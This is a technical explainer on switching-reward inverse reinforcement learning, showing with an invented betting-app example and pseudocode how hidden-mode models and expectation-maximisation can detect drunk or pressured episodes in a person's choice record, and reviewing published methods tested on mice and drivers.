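# Detecting intoxicated or socially pressured episodes in a person's behaviour with switching-reward inverse reinforcement learning

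## What does it mean to look for manipulated episodes in a record of behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of statistical methods for inferring what someone values from what they do. The analyst takes a record of a person's situations and actions and looks for a set of values under which those actions make sense. Most IRL methods fit one set of values to the whole record. Switching-reward IRL is a newer branch that lets the values change partway through and infers when the changes happened. A long record may include evenings when the person was drunk or high, or when friends pressured them to choose a certain way, and switching-reward IRL might detect those periods.

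A manipulated episode is a bounded period in which a drug or social pressure makes a person's choices differ from those they would make in the same situations if sober and unpressured. An analyst cannot observe those alternative choices and has to estimate them from other parts of the record. Someone who drinks four pints but still turns down every bet they would have turned down sober has not had a manipulated episode, because the drink did not change their choices. Someone who gives up gambling for good has not had one either, because the change has no end. The term also covers episodes that nobody else caused, such as when a person's choices change after they get drunk alone.

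### From choices to rewards

IRL takes its terms from reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state is the situation at one step, for example the bet on offer and the money left in the account. An action is what the person does in that state. A demonstration trajectory is the list of states and actions in time order. A reward function assigns each state and action a number that represents how much the person values it.

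Most of the literature joins these pieces in a Markov decision process, which adds the probability that each action leads to each next state and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The long-run value of taking action a in state s is then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where r is the reward now and V(s′) is what the person can expect to collect from the next state onwards. Reinforcement learning begins with r and works out good behaviour. IRL runs in the opposite direction. In the definition that Arora and Doshi (2018) give in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the analyst knows everything about the process except the reward, has a set of trajectories, and looks for the reward function that best explains them. The method scales: Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a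 model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, as the largest published application they know of.

People do not always take the option they value most, so the fit needs a model of choice with some slack in it. The usual one is the Boltzmann policy:

P(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions open to the person. The parameter β is choice consistency. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they settle on the best option almost every time. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, read β as the analyst's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. Economists reached the same formula from a different starting point, as Rawat and Rust explain. In their version the person always takes the best option, but partly for reasons that the observer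 cannot see, and the choices only look random from outside. The two readings fit a given record equally well. They part company over what a noisy stretch of behaviour means: more mistakes on one account, more unrecorded reasons on the other.

Taking logarithms of the formula shows that, for any two actions, the log of the ratio of their probabilities equals β times the difference between their values. Choice frequencies therefore provide information only about differences in value. Adding ten to the value of every action in a state leaves behaviour unchanged, as does doubling β and halving all the values. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. If β is fixed in advance, only the differences between values are identifiable, not their absolute levels.

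Inferring rewards from values is harder still. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the standard early statement of the problem, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and found that a large set of reward functions would make it so. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, since every action is then equally good. The Boltzmann policy rules out that solution, because a person with no rewards would choose at random, but many others remain. Rawat and Rust point out that setting each action's reward to the log of its probability always fits the behaviour perfectly, even though this reward differs from the true one. The common remedy is to assume the reward of one action in each state, but they warn that a wrong assumption can distort predictions about new circumstances without worsening the fit to the old ones.

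### A betting app

The running example, whose numbers are all invented, is a betting app that logs whether a person accepts or declines each offer, but not whether they have been drinking. The person accepts 20% of offers when sober and 70% when drunk. Sober and drunk are modes, meaning hidden conditions that each last for a stretch of time and have their own reward function. After any offer, a sober person has a 0.01 chance of being drunk at the next one, and a drunk person has a 0.09 chance of being sober. Drunk episodes therefore last 1/0.09 offers on average, or about 11, sober stretches last about 100, and in the long run the person is drunk for 10% of offers.

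| | Sober | Drunk | Pooled record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of offers | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Offers accepted | 20% | 70% | 25% |
| Chance per offer of leaving the mode | 0.01 | 0.09 | – |
| Average length of a stretch | 100 offers | 11 offers | – |
| Inferred value of accepting over declining | −1.39 | 0.85 | −1.10 |

The bottom row follows from the Boltzmann policy with choice consistency set to 1. With two options, the value of accepting relative to declining equals the log-odds of acceptance, which is ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 when sober and ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 when drunk. The change of sign means that the person would, on the whole, rather decline the bet when sober but accept it when drunk.

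The calculation is this short because of two simplifications. The first is that accepting a bet has no effect on what comes later. The future terms in Q are then the same for both actions and cancel, so the difference in value equals the difference in immediate reward. In a real app, a lost bet shrinks the balance and the company may adjust its offers to past behaviour, so the analyst would need to model those effects before inferring a reward. The second simplification is to give declining a reward of zero. Drink changes the difference by about 2.2, but the analyst cannot tell from the log whether betting became more attractive or declining became less so.

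Now suppose the analyst applies ordinary IRL to the whole log. In 1,000 offers, the person is sober for about 900 and accepts 180 of them, and is drunk for about 100 and accepts 70. The single value that makes this record most probable is ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10, which reproduces the overall rate of 250 acceptances in 1,000 offers. This value slightly overstates how much the person wants to bet when sober, and it has the wrong sign for when they are drunk. In an average drunk episode of 11 offers, it predicts about three acceptances, but the person makes about eight.

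The fitted value of −1.10 also differs from the time-weighted average of the two true values, which is −1.16, because the fit averages choice probabilities and then converts that average into a value. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) contains a general result of this kind for models trained on people's comparisons between options. When something that affects the comparisons goes unrecorded, the usual method ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the alternatives. In the betting log, that average puts declining ahead of accepting, and the ranking doesn't show that the person preferred to accept at a hundred of the offers.

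### One reward for the whole record

The pooled figure is wrong because ordinary IRL assumes one fixed reward. This assumption dates from the field's beginnings, when Ng and Russell posed the task as recovering "a reward function", in the singular, from observed behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir made explicit the accompanying assumption that the person follows a policy that stays the same over time and does not depend on what they did or saw at earlier steps. The probability of the entire record is then the product of the probabilities of the separate choices, which makes it easy to compute.

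It also makes the order of the choices irrelevant. Ordinary IRL still returns −1.10 if the betting log is shuffled at random, because it uses only the count of acceptances. But the evidence of an episode is in the order. Seventy acceptances spread evenly over a year and seventy packed into nine or ten Saturday nights give the same count, but only the second pattern suggests an episode.

A pooled reward is good enough for some purposes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used satellite-positioning traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, recorded at all times of day over 12 weeks. In its model, the probability of a whole route rises exponentially with the route's total reward. The paper learned a single set of weights on 22 features of the road, such as its speed and the number of turns, for all drivers and hours. The routes the model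 ranked most likely shared about 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, against 72% for a rule based on expected travel time. A driver at the end of a night shift may well care about different things from the same driver at noon. If so, the weights blend the two, which matters little for route planning but makes them useless for finding out what changed on the night shift.

The assumption that behaviour has a single goal becomes harder to defend as the record gets longer. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, give the example of a mouse that rushes towards the smell of food when hungry and, once fed, looks for a quiet place to rest. The mouse may well have a single goal for a few seconds, but not for several hours. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for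 Interpretable Behavior Representation*, cite fatigue, satiation and curiosity as reasons for an animal's goals to shift. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, say that ignoring such shifts merges several objectives into one function, where they can no longer be distinguished. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes a related criticism of methods for fitting AI systems to people's preferences, which treat those preferences as static even though they change and other parties can influence them. A year-long betting log will include paydays, holidays, quarrels and many evenings in the pub, and the person's goals may differ between them.

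Collecting more data does not help, because the method converges to the pooled estimate of −1.10 as the number of offers grows. A longer log only makes the analyst more confident in a figure that does not describe anyone.

If the app recorded whether the person was drunk, the analyst could treat drunkenness as part of the state. One unchanging reward function could then fit the whole log, with one value for bets offered to the person sober and another for bets offered to them drunk. The single reward fails because the record leaves out whether the person was drunk. Switching-reward IRL represents this missing condition as a hidden mode and estimates the mode probability for each step, which is the model's probability, given the record, that a certain mode was active then.

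### Finding a change, fitting a reward, naming a cause

Looking for manipulated episodes involves several tasks that are easily confused. One is detection, which means finding the change points, the steps at which the process that generates the behaviour changes. Detection needs no theory of what people want. Without modelling a person's reward function, a statistician could notice that someone who usually takes one bet in five has just taken eight out of eleven.

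Reward inference estimates what the person was acting as if they valued within each stretch. The estimate depends on the Boltzmann policy, the choice consistency, the model of the future and the zero point, and a mistake in any of them changes the estimate without moving the change points. The estimate is also hard to check. Arora and Doshi recommend scoring an inferred reward by how much value the resulting behaviour loses under the true reward, and they note that this requires knowing the true reward. The researcher knows it in a simulation, but no one knows it for a real person using a betting app.

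Attribution means working out why the behaviour changed, which is necessary before calling a stretch of unusual choices a manipulated episode. The move from 20% to 70% could come from drink, pressure from a friend, a weekend promotion with better odds that isn't in the log, or a tip about which bets pay. All of these can produce the same run of acceptances and the same fitted value of 0.85. Switching-reward IRL returns only numbered modes, and the analyst supplies labels such as "drunk".

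Animal researchers also choose the names for modes themselves, but they have more evidence to support them. Sheng and colleagues fitted three modes to the movements of mice in a labyrinth and labelled them water, home and explore. They knew that the mice were short of water and where the water port was, and the recovered policy for the water mode led from the entrance to that port. The betting log has no comparable evidence, because it shows only that the person accepts more bets for a while and then fewer.

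## How does an algorithm find hidden changes of reward in one trajectory?

Most switching-reward methods combine two older tools to estimate a reward for each mode and a mode probability for each offer from the betting log. One is a decision process with hidden modes, which describes how a person could produce such a log. The other is expectation-maximisation, a general procedure for fitting models when part of the data is missing.

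### The hidden-mode decision process

A hidden-mode Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with a set of modes added. In the version Ke and colleagues use, each mode z has its own reward function r_z, and T(y,z) is the probability that a person in mode y at one step is in mode z at the next. At every step, the person acts according to the current mode's reward function, the world moves to a new state, and the mode stays the same or changes.

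Hidden modes were first used to model changing environments. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) traces the idea to work by Choi and colleagues in 1999, in which each mode was a different environment for the agent. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) gives their example of a lift controller, whose conditions vary over the day or week. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still uses modes this way. Both the rewards and the effects of actions change with the mode, which the agent cannot observe. In switching-reward IRL, the modes are states of the person, and the analyst cannot observe them. Normally only the reward changes between modes, so a drunk person wants different things but gets the same results from the same actions.

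The transition table implies a distribution of episode lengths. In the betting example, a drunk person has a 0.09 chance of being sober at the next offer, whether they started drinking one offer ago or fifty, so 9% of drunk episodes last for a single offer and about 6% last for more than 30. Alcohol wears off more predictably than this. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* describes a semi-Markov variant, which draws a duration when a mode begins and keeps the mode for that long. The simpler table is still the usual choice.

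Each mode also needs a policy. The Boltzmann policy requires the values Q, which depend on the value V of the next state, which depends in turn on Q there. In the form that Rawat and Rust derive, the link is

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s,a)),

a smoothed maximum that approaches the value of the best action as choice consistency β grows. The analyst starts from any guess at V, computes Q from it, computes V again from Q, and repeats. Each pass shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ, so the guesses always settle on one answer, though slowly when γ is close to 1. With γ at 0.95, the value Ke and colleagues use, 100 passes leave less than 1% of the original error. The betting app skips all this because a bet there has no effect on later offers, and the two policies are simply a 20% and a 70% chance of accepting.

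### Why the likelihood sums over the modes

If the analyst knew the mode at every step, the probability of the modes and choices together would be a plain product:

p(z₁) π(a₁|s₁,z₁) × T(z₁,z₂) π(a₂|s₂,z₂) × … × T(zₙ₋₁,zₙ) π(aₙ|sₙ,zₙ).

Here p gives the probability of each mode at the first step, and π(a|s,z) is the policy of mode z. The full expression also contains the state transition probabilities, but these don't depend on the modes or rewards, so they don't affect the fit.

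The log does not record the modes, and many sequences of modes could have produced the same choices. The likelihood of the log is therefore the sum of this product over every possible sequence. For example, suppose the person accepts the first three of four offers and declines the last. With two modes, there are 16 possible sequences. For "drunk throughout", the factors are 0.10 × 0.70 for the first offer, 0.91 × 0.70 for each of the next two and 0.91 × 0.30 for the last, and their product is 0.0078. The product is 0.0056 for "sober throughout" and 0.0020 for "drunk for three offers, then sober". The products for the other thirteen sequences add up to 0.0012, so the likelihood of the log is 0.0166.

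An analyst who fitted rewards only to the most probable sequence would be treating "drunk throughout" as certain, when its probability given the choices is only 47%. Summing over the sequences includes the alternatives and weights each by its probability.

Sixteen terms are easy to list, but a log of 1,000 offers has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 302 digits. The forward pass computes the same sum without listing them. This works because, in this model, the past affects the future only through the present state and mode. At each offer the algorithm keeps two running totals, one for the sequences that end drunk and one for those that end sober. With K modes, each step takes about K² multiplications, so a log of 1,000 offers with two modes takes about 4,000.

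### The forward pass on the betting log

Each step of the forward pass uses the transition table to predict the mode, then revises the prediction using the observed choice.

At the first offer, the chance that the person is drunk is 0.10, the long-run share. They accept. The chance that they are drunk and accept is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07, and the chance that they are sober and accept is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. Given that they accepted, the chance that they are drunk is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.18) = 0.28.

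Before the second choice, the person could be drunk because they were already drunk and stayed drunk, or because they have just become drunk, so the probability that they are drunk is 0.28 × 0.91 + 0.72 × 0.01 = 0.262. A second acceptance raises it to 0.55. The remaining rows of the table repeat these two steps, with figures rounded only for display.

| Offer | Choice | Chance drunk before the choice | Drunk and makes this choice | Sober and makes this choice | Total | Chance drunk after the choice |
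|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | 0.100 | 0.100 × 0.70 = 0.070 | 0.900 × 0.20 = 0.180 | 0.250 | 0.28 |
| 2 | Accept | 0.262 | 0.262 × 0.70 = 0.183 | 0.738 × 0.20 = 0.148 | 0.331 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Accept | 0.509 | 0.509 × 0.70 = 0.356 | 0.491 × 0.20 = 0.098 | 0.454 | 0.78 |
| 4 | Decline | 0.715 | 0.715 × 0.30 = 0.215 | 0.285 × 0.80 = 0.228 | 0.442 | 0.49 |

An acceptance multiplies the odds of drunkenness by 0.70/0.20 = 3.5, and a refusal by 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. One refusal therefore undoes most of the effect of one acceptance, which is why the figure falls so sharply after the fourth offer.

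The "Total" column gives the probability of each choice given the earlier ones. Multiplying the four totals gives a likelihood of 0.0166, which equals the sum over 16 sequences. Unlike in ordinary IRL, the order of the choices affects the likelihood. If the refusal comes second instead of last, the likelihood falls to 0.0149, because the acceptances no longer form a single run. A model with one reward and a 25% acceptance rate gives 0.0117 for both orders.

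### How later offers revise earlier ones

The figure of 0.28 for the first offer uses only that offer. An analyst who reads the log afterwards also knows what the person did next, and the backward pass uses that information. It works from the end of the log to the start and computes, for each mode at each step, how probable the later choices would be if the person had been in that mode.

The refusal at the fourth offer is evidence that the person was sober then, and also that they were sober at the third. If they were drunk at the third offer, the chance of a refusal at the fourth is 0.91 × 0.30 + 0.09 × 0.80 = 0.345. If they were sober, it is 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.795, which is more than twice as high. Weighting the forward figure of 0.78 for the third offer by these two chances gives the mode probability, (0.784 × 0.345)/(0.784 × 0.345 + 0.216 × 0.795) = 0.61.

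The estimate for the first offer changes more. The probability that the person was drunk at that point is 0.28 when the offer happens, 0.78 once the next two offers have also been accepted, and 0.64 after the refusal. For the refusal itself, the probability is 0.49. Three more acceptances would raise it to 0.96, and the refusal would then look like a lapse in the middle of a drunk evening. Three more refusals would lower it to 0.14, and it would look like the first sober choice. A system that had to give a warning on the night could use only the forward pass, while someone reconstructing the evening later could use both passes.

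Analysts sometimes want one sequence of modes instead of a probability at each step. Ke and colleagues use the Viterbi algorithm to find the most probable sequence. For the four offers in the table, that sequence is drunk throughout, but the fourth offer taken alone is slightly more likely to be sober, so the choice of summary can change where an episode appears to end.

### Refitting the rewards and the transitions

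In practice, the analyst does not know the acceptance rates and transition probabilities that were given so far. Estimating either the rewards or the modes requires knowing the other. Expectation-maximisation therefore starts with a guess at the rewards and transitions and alternates between two steps. The expectation step runs the forward and backward passes under the current guess to compute the mode probabilities. The maximisation step refits the parameters, using these probabilities in place of the missing modes. Zhu and colleagues prove that the refit splits exactly into separate problems for the starting chances, the transition table and the reward of each mode.

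Estimating the rewards is ordinary IRL, except that each step counts towards a mode in proportion to the probability that the person was in that mode. In the four-offer log, the probabilities of being drunk are 0.64, 0.65, 0.61 and 0.49. They add up to 2.38 drunk offers, 1.90 of them accepted, which is a rate of 80%. The refit would raise the value of accepting when drunk from 0.85 to about 1.4. It would also raise the sober acceptance rate from 20% to 68%, an absurd result that comes from fitting two modes to only four offers.

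To update the chance of moving from one mode to another, the algorithm divides the expected number of such moves by the expected number of steps in the starting mode, excluding the last step because no move follows it. The four offers contain an expected 0.18 moves from drunk to sober and 1.90 drunk steps before the last, so the estimate rises from 0.09 to 0.094.

The whole procedure for one trajectory is as follows.

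```
Input: states s[1..n], actions a[1..n], number of modes K
Choose starting values for p, T and the rewards r[1..K]

Repeat:
    For each mode z:
        solve for Q[z] from r[z]
        set policy pi[z] by the Boltzmann formula

    Forward pass:
        f[1](z) = p(z) * pi[z](a[1] | s[1])
        f[t](z) = pi[z](a[t] | s[t]) * sum over y of f[t-1](y) * T(y,z)

    Backward pass:
        b[n](z) = 1
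        b[t](z) = sum over y of T(z,y) * pi[y](a[t+1] | s[t+1]) * b[t+1](y)

    L = sum over z of f[n](z)                      (likelihood)
    w[t](z) = f[t](z) * b[t](z) / L                (mode probability)
    m[t](y,z) = f[t](y) * T(y,z)
                * pi[z](a[t+1] | s[t+1]) * b[t+1](z) / L

    p(z)   = w[1](z)
    T(y,z) = (sum of m[t](y,z)) / (sum of w[t](y)),  t = 1..n-1
    r[z]   = reward that maximises
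             the sum over t of w[t](z) * log pi[z](a[t] | s[t])
Until L stops rising
Return the rewards, T and the mode probabilities w
```

The f values shrink at every step, and in a log of a few thousand offers they become too small for a computer to store. Programs therefore rescale them as they go, as the table above does by dividing by each total. Published methods change parts of this algorithm. For example, Ke and colleagues let the transition chances depend on the state, and Zhu and colleagues use the mode probabilities to draw a random sample of steps for each mode instead of weighting every step.

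The passes take little computing time. Fitting the rewards usually takes the most, because every new guess at a reward requires solving for its Q values again. Economists face the same problem when they fit choice models to people of several unknown types. *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (2019) credits Arcidiacono and Miller with bringing expectation-maximisation to these models in 2011. In these models, each person keeps one type for the whole record, so no transition table is needed.

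Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, save time by stopping the inner calculation after a fixed number of passes. They prove that this does not change the final estimates for some models whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. It shortened running times by up to 26% in simulations of single decision-makers. In their application to cola purchases, ignoring the hidden types (the pooling error described earlier) understated how strongly buyers respond to price by as much as 85%. A small switching model runs fairly quickly anyway. Ke and colleagues report 50 to 100 rounds and 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

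### Where the fit can get stuck

A round of expectation-maximisation never lowers the likelihood if it solves the refits exactly. The algorithm can still stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the values raises the likelihood even though a better set of values exists elsewhere.

In an extreme case, the analyst starts both betting modes with the same reward and sets the starting chances of the modes to their long-run levels. Each choice then has the same probability in both modes, so the choices provide no evidence about the mode, and the mode probabilities stay the same from the first offer to the last. The refit gives both modes the pooled value of −1.10, and the next round changes nothing. The algorithm has converged to the same result as ordinary IRL, even if the log contains obvious drunk evenings. With less artificial starting values, the algorithm can settle on a real but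 irrelevant division of the record, such as the weeks before and after payday.

The standard precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starting points and keep the best result. Zhu and colleagues used ten starting points. They also set the initial probability of staying in each mode to about 0.95, which steers the search towards longer stretches in each mode and away from rapid switching. However, they chose among the ten runs by log-likelihood on the test data, which makes their test scores less reliable because the best of ten scores is partly luck. Choosing the run using the training data or a separate validation set would avoid this problem.

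### Choosing the number of modes

The algorithm needs the number of modes in advance. Analysts cannot choose it by likelihood on the data used for fitting, because a model with an extra mode can always match the smaller model and usually also fits some of the noise. They therefore compare held-out log-likelihood, the log of the probability that the fitted model gives to behaviour not used in fitting. The forward pass computes this probability. If the four offers in the table had been held out, the two-mode model would score ln 0.0166 = −4.10 and the one-reward model ln 0.0117 = −4.45, so the comparison would favour two modes.

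In real data the score often has no clear peak. Sheng and colleagues fitted models with one to six modes to data from the mice in the labyrinth and from robot arms that people steered remotely. The held-out scores, averaged over steps, rose with every added mode.

| Number of modes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice in the labyrinth | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
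| Robot arms | −2.52 | −1.81 | −1.43 | −1.17 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

They nevertheless reported three modes for the mice and four for the robots. With five or more, the robot segments became very short, and the new modes picked out brief gripper adjustments with no obvious purpose of their own. The steady rise may occur partly because they replace the transition table with a neural network that assigns modes using the current action as well as the current state. If those assignments enter the held-out score, an extra mode gives the network another policy to match to an action it already has as input. The forward pass avoids this because it predicts each choice from earlier steps alone.

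Some analysts instead choose the number of modes with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each parameter by an amount that grows with the log of the sample size. Zhu and colleagues applied it to mice in the same labyrinth and chose two modes. Ke and colleagues divided the recordings into far longer trajectories and found that the held-out score of their best model levelled off at four modes. They reported three because the fourth only split exploration into two modes with similar rewards. Zhu and colleagues defend leaving the number to the researcher, who can then decide how finely to distinguish between goals.

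Choosing the number of modes by held-out likelihood is reasonable for describing mice but awkward for detecting manipulated episodes. It favours the division that best predicts the next bet, which may be unrelated to drink. With two modes, the betting model might group drunk evenings with paydays, and with five it might separate mild from heavy drinking. An analyst should at least check whether the suspected episodes still appear with one more or one fewer mode.

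### Why the names of the modes are arbitrary

Swapping the two modes' rewards, starting probabilities and places in the transition table leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the likelihood sums over every sequence of modes and the swap only reorders the terms. K modes can be relabelled in K! ways, so there are two equally good solutions for two modes and 120 for five, however much data the analyst has.

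"Mode 1" in one run may be "mode 2" in the next, or in another person's log, so averaging results by mode number can mix different modes. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by first fitting one model to the data from all their animals, then starting each animal's own fit from that solution. Mode numbers then tended to keep the same meaning across animals.

The fit also does not identify either mode as normal. Labelling the longer mode "sober" would be wrong for someone who drinks on most evenings, and labelling the mode with more betting "drunk" would be wrong for someone who bets less after a drink.

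Rawat and Rust explain that for any function h of the state, adding γ Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s) to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged. Each mode can have its own h, so the estimated rewards could differ between two modes with identical behaviour unless the analyst fixes the same reference point in both. In the betting example, the reference point is the reward of zero for declining.

### Modes that plan as if they would last for ever

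The usual methods compute each mode's Q values from that mode's reward alone. In the equations of Zhu and colleagues and of Sheng and colleagues, the value of the next state is the best the person could do from there under the same reward. These equations don't use the transition table. In effect, they assume that a person plans as if their current mode, sober or drunk, will never change.

The original hidden-mode process did not require the agent to ignore future changes of mode. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* notes that every hidden-mode process has an equivalent partially observable decision process, in which the agent acts without seeing the whole situation. An agent that solved this problem properly would keep its own estimate of the mode and allow for future changes. Ignoring those changes makes IRL easier because the analyst can fit each reward separately.

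The size of the error depends on how long a mode lasts compared with how far ahead the person looks. With γ at 0.95, the weights on present and future rewards add up to 20 steps. If a drunk person counted only the rewards that would arrive while they were still drunk, the discount factor would be 0.95 × 0.91 and the weights would add up to about 7 steps, compared with about 17 for a sober person. The assumption therefore distorts the short mode more than the long one, and manipulated episodes are usually the short mode. The assumption causes no error in the simple betting app, where no choice has later consequences.

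The usual model assumes that a sober person expects to stay sober, so it makes wrong predictions when people prepare for their own drinking. Suppose the app lets a person block all bets until morning, a nuisance that lowers their reward by 1, and they know they will be drunk for that evening's 11 offers. Without the block, they will accept about 7.7 of the offers, and by sober values each acceptance lowers their reward by 1.39. The block therefore prevents a loss of about 10.7, and a person who foresees this will almost certainly use it. The usual model predicts that they will use it 27% of the time, because it assumes they expect to decline every offer anyway and so see the block only as a nuisance.

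If the log shows the person blocking the app on nine evenings out of ten, the algorithm can fit a reward of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 for blocking instead of the true −1, as though the person enjoyed it. It would then predict that the person blocks the app just as often on evenings when they have no plans to drink. With enough modes, the algorithm might instead create a separate one for blocking.

Putting the transition table into the Q values is only part of the remedy. The analyst must also decide whether the sober person judges the drunk evening by sober or drunk values. By drunk values, the 7.7 acceptances are worth 0.85 each, a gain of about 6.5 that blocking the app would forfeit. So if the model assumes that people value the future as their future selves will, it predicts that the person leaves the app open. To predict the block, the model must assume that the sober person foresees the drunk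 choices but judges them by sober values. Paying to block the app in advance is evidence that a person does this.

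## What do the main methods assume, and how have they done in tests?

Switching-reward methods differ mainly in what they assume about how a person moves between modes. This matters because alcohol builds up over several drinks and wears off over hours, while a friend can start urging someone to bet in the middle of an evening and stop ten minutes later. If a method's assumption doesn't fit an episode, the method may misplace the episode's start and end or miss it altogether.

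### From separate trajectories to changes within one

Researchers first dropped the assumption of a single reward by letting different trajectories have different rewards. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) used expectation-maximisation to sort whole trajectories into groups and fit one reward to each group. One motivation was surveillance, in which an observer classifies people as normal or threatening from their behaviour. They tested the method on simulated grids and in a simple highway simulator with a human driver.

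To use this method on the betting log, an analyst could treat each evening as one trajectory. That would work if the person were either drunk or sober all evening, but not if they got drunk halfway through. Suppose they are sober for the first 11 offers and drunk for the next 11, and accept 10 of the 22. Those choices are about twice as probable for someone drunk throughout as for someone sober throughout. If the person is drunk one evening in ten, the method gives this evening only a 19% chance of being a drunk one, and it cannot represent the change at the twelfth offer.

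Later methods allowed changes within a trajectory. Some were Bayesian nonparametric methods, which infer the number of modes from the data. Zhu and colleagues explain that early versions modelled the persistence of modes poorly, so they created redundant modes and switched rapidly among them. Surana and Srivastava addressed this in 2014 with a "sticky" model that favours staying in the current mode. Such a model could add a third mode to the betting example if the person sometimes took cocaine as well as alcohol. However, Zhu and colleagues say the computation can become intractable even for problems of moderate size.

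In 2015, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, let the chance of switching depend on features of the person's situation. With this method, a betting model could learn that drunk episodes tend to start in pubs and apply this to a pub the person had never visited. The researchers tested this kind of generalisation in a simulation where an agent on a grid sometimes changed its goal on meeting a barrier. They fitted the model without any trajectory that passed one of the barriers, and it still estimated the chance of switching there almost correctly.

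They also fitted two rewards to 59 taxi trips in Singapore with the same origin and destination. One reward favoured driving there directly, and the other favoured a detour along particular roads. Drivers following the detour reward tended to keep following it at low speeds and switch away from it at high speeds. The model explained the trips better than one that gave each trip a single reward, but the score covered all 59 trips, including those used for fitting, which gives the more flexible model an advantage.

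The taxi data come from real drivers whose inferred goals changed during a trip, but those goals were inferred from the routes alone. A passenger's request for a particular road would have produced the same detour without any change in the driver's own preferences.

### Rewards that drift

In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, replaced sudden switches with gradual change. Their method, dynamic IRL, writes the reward at step t as a weighted sum of a few fixed rewards, which they call goal maps:

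r(s,t) = Σ α_k(t) u_k(s).

Here u_k is goal map k and α_k(t) is its weight at step t. Each weight follows a random walk, so it equals its previous value plus a random change with standard deviation σ. The smaller σ is, the more slowly the reward can change. Unlike a model with hidden modes, this one can represent a slightly drunk person as partway between two sets of values.

However, the smoothness makes short episodes hard to detect. In the betting example, drink raises the value of accepting by about 2.2. The simulations of Ashwood and colleagues used a σ of about 0.09. At that σ, spreading this rise evenly over 11 offers lowers the log-probability of the weights by about 29, while the choices in an average drunk episode raise the log-likelihood by only about 6. The best fit would therefore include only a fraction of the rise and attribute most of the extra acceptances to chance. A larger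 σ would let the estimated value rise faster, but the estimate would then also rise when a sober person happened to accept several offers in a row.

Dynamic IRL overcomes this by fitting a single time course to many trajectories, so a change that happens at the same step in 200 trajectories has 200 times as much evidence as a change in one. This would suit someone who starts drinking at seven every Friday and is drunk by ten. The result would describe their typical Friday, but it could not show that they stayed sober on one Friday or got drunk on a Tuesday afternoon.

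In the main simulation, an agent on a 5×5 grid was rewarded mostly for reaching water at first and for going home later. Ashwood and colleagues generated 200 trajectories of 50 steps and fitted the model to 80% of them. The model accurately recovered both goal maps and how their weights changed over time. The test favoured the method because the simulated weights followed the same kind of random walk that it assumes.

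Ashwood and colleagues then used recordings of mice in a labyrinth with 127 positions, an experiment that later papers also analysed. Ten thirsty mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours and could get water at one of the dead ends. Another ten mice had unlimited water outside the labyrinth but no water port inside it. The researchers grouped similar routes with a clustering algorithm and kept about 200 for each group of mice, to obtain trajectories with a similar time course.

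For the thirsty mice, dynamic IRL found that the reward for reaching the water port was high at first, but the reward for returning home overtook it after about six seconds. For the mice that were not thirsty, it found one set of rewards for returning home and another for exploring. It predicted held-out routes much better than methods with one fixed reward. Ashwood and colleagues say it needs over a hundred trajectories. Selecting similar routes also makes it poorly suited to a person's betting record, where the unusual evenings are of interest.

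### Switches without memory

The hierarchical inverse Q-learning of Zhu and colleagues uses a fixed transition table like the one in the betting example, so in the model a sober person is as likely to become drunk at breakfast as in a pub at midnight. This assumption suits pressure that comes and goes unpredictably, such as messages from a friend. It suits drinking less well because the chance of being drunk depends on how much the person has already drunk.

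Estimates can still be accurate when the assumption about switching is wrong. In one simulation, an agent on a 5×5 grid set out for the far corner but could give up and return to the start. It had a 30% chance of changing its goal whenever it hit a barrier, and a 50% chance of giving up at the eighth step if it had not finished. Neither rule fits a fixed transition table. The estimated probability that the agent had given up, averaged over 1,024 trajectories, still matched the truth at each step.

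The method succeeded because the transition table only provides a starting estimate, which clear choices can override. An agent walking back to the start is easy to distinguish from one walking to the opposite corner, but a single bet is much weaker evidence, so errors in the table would matter more in the betting app.

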